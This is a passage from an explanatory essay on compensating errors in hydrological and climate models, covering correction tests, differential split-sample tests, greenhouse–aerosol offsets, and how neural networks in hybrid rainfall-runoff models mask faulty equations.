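The check, which needs no satellite data, would also have caught one of the Ourthe models. VHM simulated 707 mm of evaporation a year, compared with a median of 522 mm for the 12 models, and still matched the river's annual flow. Rainfall there averages 979 mm and flow 433 mm, so VHM's evaporation and flow together exceeded rainfall by about 160 mm a year, and ε is about −37%. VHM is usually calibrated manually, and that procedure includes closing the water balance, but the common protocol prescribed an automatic calibration that left this step out.

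However, many compensating errors pass this check, because it detects errors that create, destroy or wrongly accumulate water but not errors that send water along the wrong path. GR4H and NAM, for example, differ by 240 mm in interception, yet the water balance closes in both.

### Correcting one part at a time

If a measurement disagrees with a model's internal value, the modeller can find out whether the rest of the model has come to depend on the error. The procedure is short:

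1. Choose one part of the model for which a trustworthy measurement exists.
2. Replace the simulated value with the measured one and leave everything else alone, including all the other parameters.
3. Rerun the model and compare its output with the observations, before any recalibration.

In the worked example, the model's evaporation is 450 mm, but the measured value is 600 mm. Using the measured value changes the model's flow from 400 mm, which matched the observed flow, to 1000 − 600 − 150 = 250 mm, which is 150 mm too low. Something else in the model must have been offsetting the evaporation error. If that had been the only error, with no leakage, the model's flow would have been 550 mm before the correction and 400 mm after it.

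Correcting only the leakage is no better, since it raises the flow to 550 mm. The fit recovers only when both corrections are made together. Anyone who improves a model piece by piece and keeps only the changes that raise the score would therefore reject each necessary correction.

The size of the score is not the only thing to look at. Let a be the output error that comes from the part being corrected, and b the output error from everything else. If the two simply add, the total is a + b before the correction and b after it. Three cases of the same evaporation error differ only in b:

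| Error from evaporation (a), mm | Error from the rest (b), mm | Flow error before, mm | Flow error after, mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +150 | 0 | +150 | 0 |
| +150 | −150 | 0 | −150 |
| +150 | −50 | +100 | −50 |

In the last row, the correction improves the fit even though the two errors were partly cancelling. The output gets worse only if a and b have opposite signs and a is less than twice the size of b. A modeller who watches only the score would therefore miss the partial cancellation. The change in the error's sign reveals it, because the flow was too high before the correction and is too low afterwards. Examining the errors month by month is therefore better than comparing two values of NSE, which loses the signs by squaring the errors.

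In a real model the parts interact, so the errors do not simply add. Raising evaporation dries the soil, so less of the next storm's rain reaches the river. Sometimes the model cannot produce the corrected value at all. If evaporation on the Ourthe really continued at 1.3 mm a day through September 2016, as GR4H simulated, M5 could not have matched it because its root zone was already empty. That failure would point to the size of the root zone as a source of error.

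Hughes and colleagues came close to this test in Australia, where they found that GR4J fitted worse without its groundwater exchange. They departed from the procedure above by recalibrating the model afterwards, so the other parameters could compensate for the change. However, zero exchange was a plausible value, not a measured one. If the catchments do lose water underground, removing that loss would make even a sound model fit worse.

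Researchers can run the same test on a language model by correcting one step of its written reasoning or altering one of its internal activations, then letting it finish.

### When the measurement is not the same thing as the model variable

All comparisons of this kind face the problem of commensurability. Even a perfect soil sensor and a perfect catchment-wide model would give different values, so a mismatch alone does not prove that the model is wrong. This problem affects the correction test more than a simple comparison, because the test puts the measured value directly into the equations.

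Satellites cover whole catchments, but they measure radiation or gravity, which another model must convert into evaporation or soil water. One such model, GLEAM, has its own layered soil and a separate interception formula. On the Ourthe, its evaporation excluding interception is 94% of the potential rate, so its soil almost never runs short of water. Most of the hydrological models cut summer evaporation to about 73% of potential. When M5 dries out and GLEAM does not, either model could be wrong. The images of vegetation are better evidence against M5 because they do not depend on GLEAM's soil equations, although leaves can stay green for a while after a plant has begun to save water.

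Soil moisture comparisons show how easily models can agree with data. Radar senses only the surface, so the satellite product estimates deeper moisture by smoothing and delaying the surface signal over a time T, which the user chooses. Bouaziz and colleagues gave each model the T that suited it best. The rank correlations were then between 0.88 and 0.90 for all the models, higher than the 0.43 to 0.56 that a validation study found between the satellite product and sensors in the ground at other sites. These high correlations hardly test the models, because each model was compared with a version of the data chosen to fit it. The chosen values of T are more useful. They ranged from 15 to 60 days, so the models' root zones respond to weather at very different speeds and cannot all be right.

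One way to address the problem is to compare patterns instead of absolute amounts. A sensor that reads too wet by a constant amount still shows when the soil dries and which of two summers was drier. Kelleher, McGlynn and Wagener (2017), in *Characterizing and reducing equifinality by constraining a distributed catchment model*, started with 10,000 parameter sets and first narrowed them down using flow and snow data. They then kept the sets that produced the expected pattern of groundwater depth across the catchment, which did not require knowing the exact depth at any point. However, comparing patterns cannot reveal an error in the total amount, as the satellite evaporation data for the Volta illustrated.

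Another reply is to attach error bounds to the measurement and count only disagreements that exceed them. Bouaziz and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the Ourthe's median annual flow at 11%. All 12 models were within 6%, so annual flow could not meaningfully rank them. Two signatures of the same flow record, flashiness (how abruptly flow rises and falls) and the base flow index, did distinguish between the models. Their uncertainties were 12% and 9%, respectively, and most models missed by more than that. WALRUS, for example, underestimated the base flow index by 70%.

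Bouaziz and colleagues allowed true interception to be up to 50% above GLEAM's estimate, because GLEAM probably underestimates it. This gives a range of 189 to about 284 mm. FLEX-Topo and wflow_hbv, at roughly 250 mm, fall inside it, while GR4H is too low and NAM too high. Field measurements vary too much to confirm which models are right, with published values for individual forests ranging from 27% to 50% of rainfall.

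Bounds can also be too narrow. Bouaziz and colleagues estimated that the uncertainty in the satellite's count of snow days is below 2%. They assumed that each 500-metre cell is misclassified at random, so that mistakes in different cells largely average out. But the most common mistake is to confuse snow with cloud, and a bank of cloud covers many cells at once, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

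The correction test can also use bounds, with the modeller trying every value that the measurement allows instead of a single one. If evaporation in the worked example is known to be 600 ± 50 mm, the corrected flow lies between 200 and 300 mm, and the model fails for every possible value. If the uncertainty is 150 mm, which is how far apart two satellite estimates were at Sainte-Marie, the corrected flow lies between 100 and 400 mm. The model's own 450 mm of evaporation is then among the permitted values, and the modeller cannot tell from the test whether the model has errors that cancel or no errors.

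## Testing under conditions where the errors stop cancelling

Modellers often have only the flow record, with no measurements of evaporation or soil water, but they can still detect compensating errors if the weather varied enough over that record. The wrong model in the original worked example was exact in a 1000 mm year but 30 mm too low in an 800 mm year, so testing it on dry years would have revealed the problem without any new instruments. Stress tests of AI systems rely on the same principle.

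### Klemeš's four tests

Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed to match the difficulty of the test to the difficulty of the job. The scheme has four tests:

- In the split-sample test, the modeller calibrates on one part of the record and tests on another part with a similar climate.
- In the proxy-basin test, the modeller calibrates on one basin and tests on another.
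- In the differential split-sample test, the modeller calibrates on one kind of climate and tests on a different kind, for example on wet years and then on dry ones.
- In the proxy-basin differential split-sample test, both the basin and the climate change.

A model that only has to extend a record under a steady climate needs to pass the split-sample test, while one meant to predict flow in a drier future should also pass the differential split-sample test. Klemeš said that the scheme contained no original ideas, that its power was "rather modest", and that even passing every test was necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate.

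Even so, modellers mostly ignored it. More than twenty years later, Andréassian, Perrin and colleagues (2009), in *HESS Opinions “Crash tests for a standardized evaluation of hydrological models”*, found that only the split-sample test was in standard use. They suspect that modellers avoided the full scheme because its results were so disappointing. They cite Le Moine's results for GR4J on 600 French catchments, where the median NSE, calculated on the square roots of the flows, was 0.80 in the split-sample test, 0.79 in the differential test, 0.55 in the proxy-basin test and 0.54 when both basin and climate changed.

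Nearly all of the drop, which Andréassian and colleagues call drastic, comes from changing the basin. That part of the drop is weak evidence of compensating errors, because another basin has different soils and rocks, and parameter values that were right for the first may be wrong for the second. The change of climate lowered GR4J's score by only 0.01. Perhaps the model still works well when the climate changes, or perhaps the wet and dry periods in the French records did not differ enough to test this.

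### Why a random split does not expose compensation

In the reversed worked example, the real catchment loses 450 mm to evaporation in a year with 1000 mm of rain and leaks 150 mm every year, while the model has no leakage term. Evaporation is again proportional to rain. If half the years on record have 1200 mm of rain and half have 800 mm, the real flow is 510 mm in wet years and 290 mm in dry ones. The model's flow is P(1 − e/1000), where P is the year's rainfall and e, the only parameter, is evaporation in a 1000 mm year. The modeller chooses e to match the total flow.

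| Calibration years | Calibrated e, mm | Test years | Simulated mean flow, mm | True mean flow, mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet and dry mixed | 600 | Wet and dry mixed | 400 | 400 |
| Wet only | 575 | Dry only | 340 | 290 |
| Dry only | 637.5 | Wet only | 435 | 510 |

If the modeller splits the record at random, each half will contain about as many wet years as dry ones. The model is 30 mm too low in every wet year and 30 mm too high in every dry year, so its average error is close to zero in both halves. NSE for the annual flows is about 0.93 in both. A random split can expose overfitting but not the missing leak, because both halves have the same leak and the same mixture of weather, so extra evaporation can make up for the leak in each.

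The differential test changes that mixture by calibrating the model on one kind of year and testing it on the other. The model simulates 17% too much flow in dry years when calibrated on wet ones, and 15% too little in wet years when calibrated on dry ones. Another clue is that e, the evaporation in a 1000 mm year, shifts by more than 60 mm depending on which years the modeller uses for calibration, although it is supposed to be a fixed property of the catchment.

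A modeller with a randomly split record can recover some of this information by plotting each year's error against rainfall. The plot would make the errors of −30 and +30 mm obvious. They are hidden only when the modeller averages them or reduces them to a score.

The test works here because evaporation falls in a dry year while leakage stays fixed. If leakage were also proportional to rain, the test year's row of the sensitivity matrix would be a multiple of the calibration row, and the errors would cancel in every year, however wet or dry. A modeller therefore needs some idea of which errors might be cancelling before choosing conditions to separate them. Dry years would probably not resolve the disagreement on the Ourthe over how much rain evaporates from leaves and how much from soil, unless drought changes the two in different proportions.

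### A large test in Australia

Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, ran the test on 216 catchments in south-eastern Australia, where rainfall varies unusually strongly from decade to decade. The models were GR4J, SIMHYD and the six-parameter MORDOR6. In an ordinary differential test, the modeller picks two or three periods in advance, so they must already know whether rainfall, temperature or something else will cause trouble. Coron and colleagues avoided this choice by sliding a ten-year window along each record one year at a time, calibrating the models on every window, and testing each calibration on every window that did not overlap with it. This gave up to 156 tests per catchment.

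A model may do badly in a dry decade because dry decades are hard to simulate, whatever the parameters. To separate this from the cost of moving parameters between periods, the team calculated

loss = ε(D→R)/ε(R→R) − 1,

where ε(D→R) is the model's error in period R with parameters calibrated on period D, and ε(R→R) is its error in R with parameters calibrated on R itself. The error measure ε combines the root-mean-square error of the square roots of the flows with the error in total volume. A loss of 20% means that borrowed parameters make the error 20% larger than it needed to be.

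| Model | Loss when rainfall is similar | Loss when the calibration period is 15% wetter |
|---|---|---|
| GR4J | about 18% | about 30% |
| MORDOR6 | about 18% | about 40% |
| SIMHYD | about 20% | about 30% |

Models lost more performance when moved from wet conditions to dry than from dry to wet. The loss showed no comparable trend with changes in temperature or potential evaporation, probably because water limits flow in this region more than heat does.

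The errors in total volume closely match the example. When mean rainfall was similar in the two periods, GR4J's volume error was close to zero in the great majority of catchments. When rainfall differed by 10–20% and potential evaporation by 1–2%, the three models' total volumes were off by about 20% on average. The models simulated too much flow after calibration on a wetter period and too little after calibration on a drier one. An ordinary split into periods of similar climate would not have revealed most of this error. An earlier study of 61 Australian catchments, which Coron and colleagues set out to extend, concluded that modellers should not transfer parameters when mean rainfall changes by more than 15%.

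The averages hide large differences between catchments. On the Rose River, simulations of 1978–1987 were similar whichever decade the model was calibrated on. On Pranjip Creek they ranged widely from too high to too low, in an order that almost exactly followed the difference in rainfall between the calibration decade and the simulated one. Coron and colleagues could not explain the contrast from catchment or climate characteristics, though the worst cases tended to be catchments where little of the rain becomes flow, so that a small percentage error in evaporation causes a large percentage error in flow.

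The Pranjip Creek result could come from compensating errors or from a change in how the catchment behaves, and the flow record alone does not separate these explanations. Coron and colleagues suspect that the models simulate the water budget wrongly. Groundwater exchange is hard to identify, and calibration can absorb errors in the rainfall data that later change in size. But they also raise the possibility that the catchments themselves behave differently in wet and dry periods. A model that was right about a wet decade would then fail in a drought because different processes were dominant. The direction of the error matches a missing leak in the example, but it would be the same if real evaporation fell proportionally less than rain.

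The test also becomes less independent as modellers use it to revise the model. If a model fails in the dry decade and the modeller changes the equations until it passes, the dry decade has become calibration data, and the modeller needs another drought to test the result. Hydrologists can often find one in another catchment. Climate modellers have more trouble finding an independent test, because there is only one Earth and they already know how much it has warmed.

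### Greenhouse warming and aerosol cooling

In climate models, the best-documented pair of offsetting quantities is the warming from greenhouse gases and the cooling from aerosols, which are fine particles in the air, many of them from burning fuel. Aerosols reflect sunlight and make clouds more reflective. Over the twentieth century, people emitted more greenhouse gases and more aerosols, so the warming and cooling grew together and partly cancelled.

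Climate scientists describe a disturbance to the planet's energy balance as a forcing, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Greenhouse gases have a positive forcing and aerosols a negative one. Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, relates the total to the warming through a simple energy balance,

Q = F − T/S.

Here F is the total forcing and T is the surface warming so far, about 0.7°C. S is the climate sensitivity, the warming needed to offset each W/m² of forcing. T/S is the extra heat that the warmer planet radiates to space. The rest of the forcing, Q, goes mainly into the ocean, and Knutti puts it at 0.7 ± 0.2 W/m². Scientists usually state sensitivity as the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Since a doubling adds about 3.7 W/m², a sensitivity of 3°C corresponds to S = 3/3.7, or 0.81°C per W/m².

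With T and Q fixed by observation, the equation has two unknowns. For any sensitivity there is a forcing that gives the observed warming:

F = 0.7 + 0.7/S.

The table shows this calculation for three sensitivities. It uses 2.6 W/m² for the forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases in 2005, the figure used in *Reply to “Comments on ‘Why Hasn’t Earth Warmed as Much as Expected?’”* (Schwartz, Charlson and colleagues, 2012). The last column gives the eventual warming if those gases stayed at their 2005 level and every other influence disappeared.

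| Warming per doubling of CO₂, °C | Total forcing that fits the past, W/m² | Part due to aerosols and everything else, W/m² | Eventual warming from the greenhouse gases alone, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −1.0 | 2.1 |
| 4.5 | 1.3 | −1.3 | 3.2 |

All three rows fit the same past, just as 450 mm of evaporation and 150 mm of leakage fitted the same river as 600 mm of evaporation and no leakage. The rows diverge when conditions change, and there is good reason to expect they will. Aerosols stay in the air for about a week, while greenhouse gases last for decades to centuries. Governments also have health reasons to reduce aerosols, whatever they do about carbon dioxide.

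Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that the total forcing from human activity differed by a factor of two across a wide range of climate models, and that models with higher sensitivity tended to have smaller forcing. Much of the uncertainty in total forcing came from a threefold range in the aerosol forcing that modellers used. Knutti found the same tendency in the next generation of models, with a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and total forcing, and thought it unlikely to be due to chance.

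A correlation of −0.5 is weak. To measure its effect, Knutti ran a simpler climate model many times with different sensitivities and aerosol forcings. In some sets of runs the two quantities were uncorrelated, and in others they were weakly or strongly correlated. The weak correlation narrowed the spread of simulated warming by only about 20%. A correlation of −0.8 narrowed it by more than half in the twentieth century but had little effect in 2100, when greenhouse gases dominate and the spread depends mostly on sensitivity. The correlation does not reduce the uncertainty in sensitivity. The offset therefore explains only part of the models' close agreement about the past.

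### Whether past warming tests the models

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a chart on which simulated and observed warming agreed closely over the twentieth century. *Quantifying climate change* (Schwartz, Charlson and Rodhe, 2007) argued that the agreement was too close. The IPCC's range for total human forcing was 0.6 to 2.4 W/m², a factor of four. The warming in 58 runs of 14 models ranged only from about 0.5 to 1.0°C, a factor of two, even though other differences between the models should have widened the range. Either the modellers had not used the full range of possible forcings, or they had paired high sensitivities with low forcings. In both cases, the paper said, the narrow range "gives a false sense of the certainty that has been achieved". It proposed running the models over the full range of forcings, and also giving every model the same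 forcing and comparing the results.

Several IPCC lead authors replied that the critique ignored or misread some of their report's key findings, according to RealClimate (2007), a blog written by climate scientists. Knutti instead accepted the correlation between sensitivity and forcing but disputed what followed from it. Modellers know how much the world has warmed, and this can influence their choices, consciously or not. It is therefore better to treat past warming as a constraint that rules out combinations of sensitivity and forcing that do not fit, rather than treating simulated warming only as a finished model's prediction. On this view, the correlation is to be expected, since the observation restricts the combination without fixing either part.

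Defending the models this way means giving up the chart as evidence for them. An observation that helped to choose a model cannot later verify it, because the modeller would have kept adjusting or selecting models until one matched the observation. Knutti likewise notes that a model that replicates only global temperature need not be correct. Researchers attribute the warming to humans using patterns in space and time, and they let the size of the response vary, so that conclusion never depended on the chart.

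In *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*, Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) report that correcting programming errors in their Hamburg institute's model doubled its climate sensitivity to about 7°C, because low tropical clouds now dissolved quickly as the simulated climate warmed. The previous version had already warmed more than the real world, so the team set a target of about 3°C and adjusted how clouds form and mix with the surrounding air until the sensitivity fell to 2.8°C. The finished model reproduces the warming of the past century very well, which confirms that the tuning succeeded.

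Few centres have been so explicit. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite a survey of 23 centres in which 35% called twentieth-century warming an important target in developing their models, and 30% said they did not consider it at all. Even the second group may have chosen among published forcing estimates or cloud schemes that others had judged by how well they fit past temperatures.

Data used to fit a model can still show that something is wrong with it if no adjustment makes the model match them, as when every parameter set fails the limits of acceptability. Mauritsen and Roeckner also considered keeping a high climate sensitivity and offsetting it with strong aerosol cooling, but that version would have been colder than observed in the second half of the twentieth century. Matching the total warming is easier than matching its course over time, because aerosol cooling grew and then levelled off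 from about the 1970s while greenhouse gases kept rising.

The disagreement was sharper over what else past warming can establish. Only 7 of the 23 models that Knutti studied included the brightening of clouds by aerosols, and only 5 included a second effect of aerosols on clouds. When Knutti added an extra −0.5 W/m² of aerosol forcing to the simpler model, its warming no longer matched the record. An extra −1 W/m² halved the simulated warming. With the extra −0.5 W/m², the average sensitivity would have to rise by at least 2°C, to 5.2°C, to match the record again. Knutti concluded that the aerosol effect was most likely small, but allowed that the models' agreement with the record might be partly spurious.

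In the 2012 reply, Schwartz and colleagues rejected that kind of inference as circular. Inferring weak aerosol cooling from the warming record requires assuming a sensitivity, and modellers may have judged the sensitivity by the same record. The table above supports them, because it shows that the record can narrow the aerosol forcing only if independent evidence narrows the sensitivity, or vice versa. Knutti is right that the projections should include every pair of sensitivity and forcing that fits the record, but concedes that the available models probably do not cover the full range.

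### Using the difference between the hemispheres

A second observation can separate the two effects if they contribute to it in different proportions. Greenhouse gases last long enough to spread around the globe, but aerosols do not, and most aerosol sources are in the Northern Hemisphere. Strong aerosol cooling should therefore hold back warming more in the north than in the south.

In a simplified version, greenhouse gases warm both hemispheres by G, and aerosols cool the planet by A on average, with three quarters of the cooling in the north. The north warms by G − 1.5A and the south by G − 0.5A. The global average warming is G − A, and the north warms by A less than the south.

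| | G, °C | A, °C | Global warming, °C | North minus south, °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response, weak aerosols | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Strong response, strong aerosols | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

Unlike the global average, the difference between the hemispheres can distinguish the two cases. Measured evaporation served the same purpose in the catchment.

*Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (Wang, Soden and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to 30 latest-generation climate models, whose sensitivities range from 1.8 to 5.6°C. Much of that range comes from cloud feedback, the change in clouds as the surface warms, which can amplify the warming. Models with a stronger cloud feedback also tended to have stronger cooling from the effect of aerosols on clouds, and this relationship accounted for 60% of the variance between models. It accounted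 for 83% among the 15 models that best reproduced past warming, but only 17% among the other 15. This suggests that much of the relationship arose because modellers, deliberately or not, fitted their models to the historical record. Wang and colleagues also considered whether a physical process links the two effects, but found no evidence of one.

Wang and colleagues then compared the nine models with the strongest cloud feedback with the nine that had the weakest. The global temperatures of the two groups were hard to tell apart, and both broadly agreed with observations. But in the strong-feedback models, the southern hemisphere warmed more than the northern from 1950 to 2000, and the observed difference between the hemispheres agreed better with the weak-feedback group. Wang and colleagues infer that the high-sensitivity models exaggerate the effect of aerosols on clouds. Co-author Gabriel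 Vecchi points out in a summary by NOAA (2021), the US agency that funded part of the work, that a high sensitivity would require much more aggressive cuts in carbon emissions.

### Finding which part is wrong

The simplified version assumed that greenhouse gases warm both hemispheres equally. In models the north warms faster, partly because it has more land and the Arctic loses sea ice. If this adds hG to the difference between the hemispheres, where h is the size of the imbalance, then

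north minus south = hG − A.

Suppose the weak pair in the table is correct and the real h is 0.2. The observed difference is then 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1°C. A model with the correct G and A but h = 0.5 simulates 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2°C, so it fails the test even though its sensitivity and aerosols are right. A model with the strong pair and h = 0.5 simulates 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1°C and passes with all three values wrong. Two observations cannot determine three unknowns, and a modeller who adjusts the first model's aerosols to fix the mismatch would create a new set of compensating errors.

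He, Clement and colleagues (2026), in *Climate models exaggerate greenhouse gas impact on recent interhemispheric temperature patterns and tropical climate*, argue that the fault lies in the models' response to greenhouse gases. In 542 simulations covering 1950 to 2014, sea surface temperatures generally rose faster in the northern oceans than in the southern ones, whereas in reality they rose more slowly. The observed trend was at about the 1st percentile of the simulated trends in one temperature data set and at about the 3rd in two others, so natural variability is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

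To find the cause, He and colleagues took simulations that each vary only one influence and calculated which combination best reproduces the observed record. In the models, greenhouse gases contribute nearly twice as much as aerosols to the difference between the hemispheres, while the observations suggest the reverse. But the two simulated contributions have a correlation of −0.75, because greenhouse gases and aerosols pushed the difference in opposite directions over much the same decades. He and colleagues therefore could not determine whether the models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases, too weakly to aerosols, or both.

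They next rearranged the two contributions into two uncorrelated patterns. The first is roughly the greenhouse contribution minus the aerosol contribution, and is close to a steady trend. The second is roughly their sum, in which the trends cancel and leave the slower rise and fall of aerosol cooling from decade to decade. Models and observations agreed on the size of the decadal pattern, but the trend pattern had opposite signs in the two. Models with a higher sensitivity had a larger trend error, and the strength of the aerosol effect on clouds predicted that error less well. They also propose a mechanism in which the models' greenhouse warming weakens the winds over some seas, so less water evaporates and those seas warm further.

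The rearrangement alone does not show which response is wrong. Because the trend pattern is a difference, reducing its weight lowers the greenhouse contribution and raises the aerosol contribution by almost the same amount. The argument that the greenhouse response is wrong therefore depends on the comparison between models and on the wind mechanism. The comparison is suggestive, but sensitivity and aerosol effects are correlated in these models. The method also takes the timing of each influence from the models being tested. It works only for certain periods, because aerosol emissions fell after about 1980, so both influences then pushed the difference between the hemispheres in the same direction.

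In both studies, low-sensitivity models fit the hemispheres better, but the high-sensitivity models failed in nearly opposite ways. Wang and colleagues found that these models warmed the north too little, while He and colleagues found that they warmed it too much. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Wang and colleagues used land and sea temperatures and emphasised the years up to 2000, whereas He and colleagues used only sea temperatures and fitted a trend ending in 2014. A model with strong aerosol effects and high sensitivity could plausibly show both failures, because its north would be too cold while aerosol emissions are high and then warm too fast once they fall. Low sensitivity alone does not ensure a good fit, since only two of the models He and colleagues examined had a trend of the right sign.

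In 2007, Schwartz and colleagues proposed giving every model the same forcing. Any remaining differences in simulated warming would then come from the models' responses and their internal variability, but the test would not show which response is right. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues argued that the only realistic way forward was to greatly reduce the uncertainty in the aerosol forcing itself. That means measuring an intermediate quantity, as hydrologists do when they put instruments in the soil.

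## Neural networks that make up for wrong equations in hydrological models

A change of climate exposes compensating errors only if the model's parameters stay the same while the weather changes. In some recent hydrological models, a neural network takes weather data as input and outputs a new parameter set every day, so it can replace a compensation that would fail in a dry year with one that works.

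### How a hybrid model works

Hydrologists call this combination a hybrid model. It is also called differentiable if a computer can trace the error in simulated flow back through the equations to the network's weights, so that the whole model can be trained together. The network is usually a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes weather data day by day and carries a list of numbers, its cell state, from each day to the next. An LSTM can simulate river flow by itself, but in a hybrid it outputs parameter values that a conventional water-balance model uses to calculate the flow. Modellers hope to get the accuracy of a neural network while keeping stores and fluxes with names and units.

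In the reversed worked example, the model lacks the real catchment's 150 mm of leakage, and keeping its evaporation parameter e constant left opposite flow errors in wet and dry years. A network trained on both kinds of year can set e to 575 mm when rainfall is 1200 mm and to 637.5 mm when it is 800 mm. In both cases the modelled flow is then exact, but the modelled evaporation is still 150 mm too high.

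Sometimes the network does repair the equation. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) uses a store whose true outflow is Q = S^1.2/24, where S is the stored water. A modeller who wrongly assumes Q = S/k still gets both the outflow and the stored water right if the network sets k = 24/S^0.2 each day. This k is about 15 days when the store holds 10 mm and just under 10 days when it holds 100 mm. The modeller cannot tell this repair from the false evaporation by looking at the flow record.

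### Replacing the equations with nonsense

In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) tested how much error in a hydrological model's equations a neural network can make up for. They trained one LSTM on flows from 669 British catchments between 1980 and 1997, and scored it on flows from 1998 to 2008. Each day, the LSTM sets the eight parameters of the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), a conventional model with five stores. That makes 2,920 parameter values a year in each catchment, against 365 observed flows, although the same network weights generate all the parameter values.

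They then replaced it with two worse models. One was a single bucket with two parameters, a drainage rate and a factor that scales evaporation. The other, named NonSense, had its stores in the wrong order. Rain entered the groundwater store first, then the store for sideways flow, and finally the soil, from which it flowed into the river.

| Conventional part | Median NSE, constant parameters | Median NSE, network sets parameters daily | Median correlation of the hybrid's soil water with reference data |
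|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The LSTM without a water-balance model scored 0.87. The NonSense hybrid beat the ordinary SHM in 60% of catchments, and the single-bucket hybrid beat the SHM hybrid. The pattern was the same in 60 near-natural catchments, so dams and withdrawals do not explain it. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against choosing between hybrid models by flow scores alone.

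Conservation of mass was harder for the network to overcome. The SHM hybrid had an NSE below zero in 44 catchments, against 3 for the LSTM alone. In 37 of the 44, SHM without a network also did very badly, which suggests faulty weather data. An LSTM on its own can correct for biased rainfall because nothing forces it to conserve water. The single bucket does conserve water, but the network can remove surplus rain directly through the bucket's evaporation factor, which can go from 0 to 1.5. That may be why the single-bucket hybrid outscored the SHM hybrid, in which case errors in evaporation were compensating for errors in rainfall.

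To check the internal states, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the simulated soil water with ERA5-Land, a data set in which a land-surface model calculates soil moisture from past weather. The hybrids had not been trained on it. The correlation was 0.86 for the SHM hybrid, but it was also 0.85 for NonSense and 0.86 for SHM with constant parameters, so the SHM hybrid's score is weak evidence that its internal workings are realistic. As with total water storage on the Ourthe, almost any store that receives the same weather will rise and fall at roughly the right times. The comparison was also lenient, because it used whichever of four soil depths matched best.

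The parameters were more informative, because they would stay constant if the equations were perfect. In one catchment, two of them rose and fell with the seasons. In another, most of them jumped from day to day. The network had raised NSE from 0.73 to 0.90 in this second catchment, four times the gain in the first. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute the rapid jumps to the network compensating for processes that SHM lacks.

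### Measuring the network's activity

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues turned this observation into a number, using entropy as a measure of how much a set of values varies over time:

H = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx,

where p is the distribution of the values. A quantity spread evenly over a range of width w has entropy ln w, so a nearly constant quantity has a very negative entropy.

The researchers first measured the entropy of the daily parameters, but this favoured models with superfluous ones. A parameter that stays within a hundredth of its range adds ln 0.01, or −4.6, to the total, and one model with an unnecessary parameter ranked ahead of the true model. They therefore switched to the LSTM's hidden states, the numbers from which it calculates the parameters. Every network in a comparison has the same number of hidden states, and all of them lie between −1 and 1. The benchmark is an LSTM without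 a water-balance model. If a hybrid has lower entropy than the benchmark, its equations presumably made the task easier. Higher entropy presumably means that the network had to counteract them.

The measure worked as intended on artificial data, where the true equations were known. The network coupled to those equations held all three parameters almost constant at their correct values and had the lowest entropy of any model. When the equations included an unnecessary threshold, the network set it to zero. When the equations were wrong, the parameters varied widely and the entropy rose above the benchmark. All these models fitted the flow almost perfectly, so NSE could not have been used to rank them.

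The results on 671 real British catchments were less favorable to the equations. Multiplying all 64 hidden states by c adds 64 ln c to the entropy, so the last column expresses each entropy difference as the equivalent factor c.

| Model | Median entropy | Equivalent widening of every hidden state's range |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone | −151.2 | 1 |
| NonSense hybrid | −128.2 | 1.4 times |
| SHM hybrid | −113.1 | 1.8 times |
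| Single-bucket hybrid | −111.0 | 1.9 times |

The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of catchments, and the SHM hybrid had the lowest in only eight catchments.

It is odd that NonSense did best among the hybrids, and Álvarez Chaves and colleagues looked inside one catchment to find out why. The soil store releases water according to

outflow = inflow × (S/S_max)^β,

where S is the water in the store and S_max, its capacity, is one of the parameters the network sets. The network kept S_max close to S, so the ratio stayed near 1 and water passed straight through. It also held the groundwater store at an almost constant level. What remained behaved like a single store with a delay. In the same catchment the SHM hybrid hardly used its groundwater store and sent most of the water through the fast one, although its simulated flow gave no hint of this. Low entropy can therefore mean that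 the equations are right or that they are easy to bypass, and a modeller has to inspect the parameters and stores to find out which.

The measure has other weaknesses. It is easiest to interpret when the models fit equally well, as they did on the artificial data but not across Britain. Some of the extra activity may also arise because the network outputs parameters instead of flow, rather than because the equations are wrong. One of the paper's referees, in *Review for HESS manuscript*, doubted that the findings were conclusive. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026), however, compares five versions of a mass-conserving model and finds that physically meaningful constraints improved its predictions more than added complexity did, so the British result may depend on the particular equations. Even so, the bypassed stores are enough to justify the warning of Guthke, Álvarez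 Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, that it is "risky at best" to call a hybrid interpretable because of the equations its builders prescribed.

### Reading soil moisture from a network trained on river flow

An LSTM without a water-balance model has no soil store to inspect, but it may still keep track of soil moisture in some form. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, looked for it with a probe, a small model that reads a quantity from a network's internal numbers. Researchers who study language models use the same tool. Training a probe takes five steps:

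1. Train the network on river flow, then freeze its weights.
2. Run it and record the cell state, here 64 numbers, for every catchment and day.
3. Pair each record with the soil moisture of the same catchment on the same day.
4. Fit a linear formula, soil moisture = b + w₁c₁ + … + w₆₄c₆₄, where the c's are the cell-state numbers, with a penalty that keeps the weights w small.
5. Compare the formula's output with the soil moisture data, preferably for days that step 4 did not use.

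The formula is deliberately simple because a more powerful probe could itself compute soil moisture from related information, and the result would then reveal little about the network.

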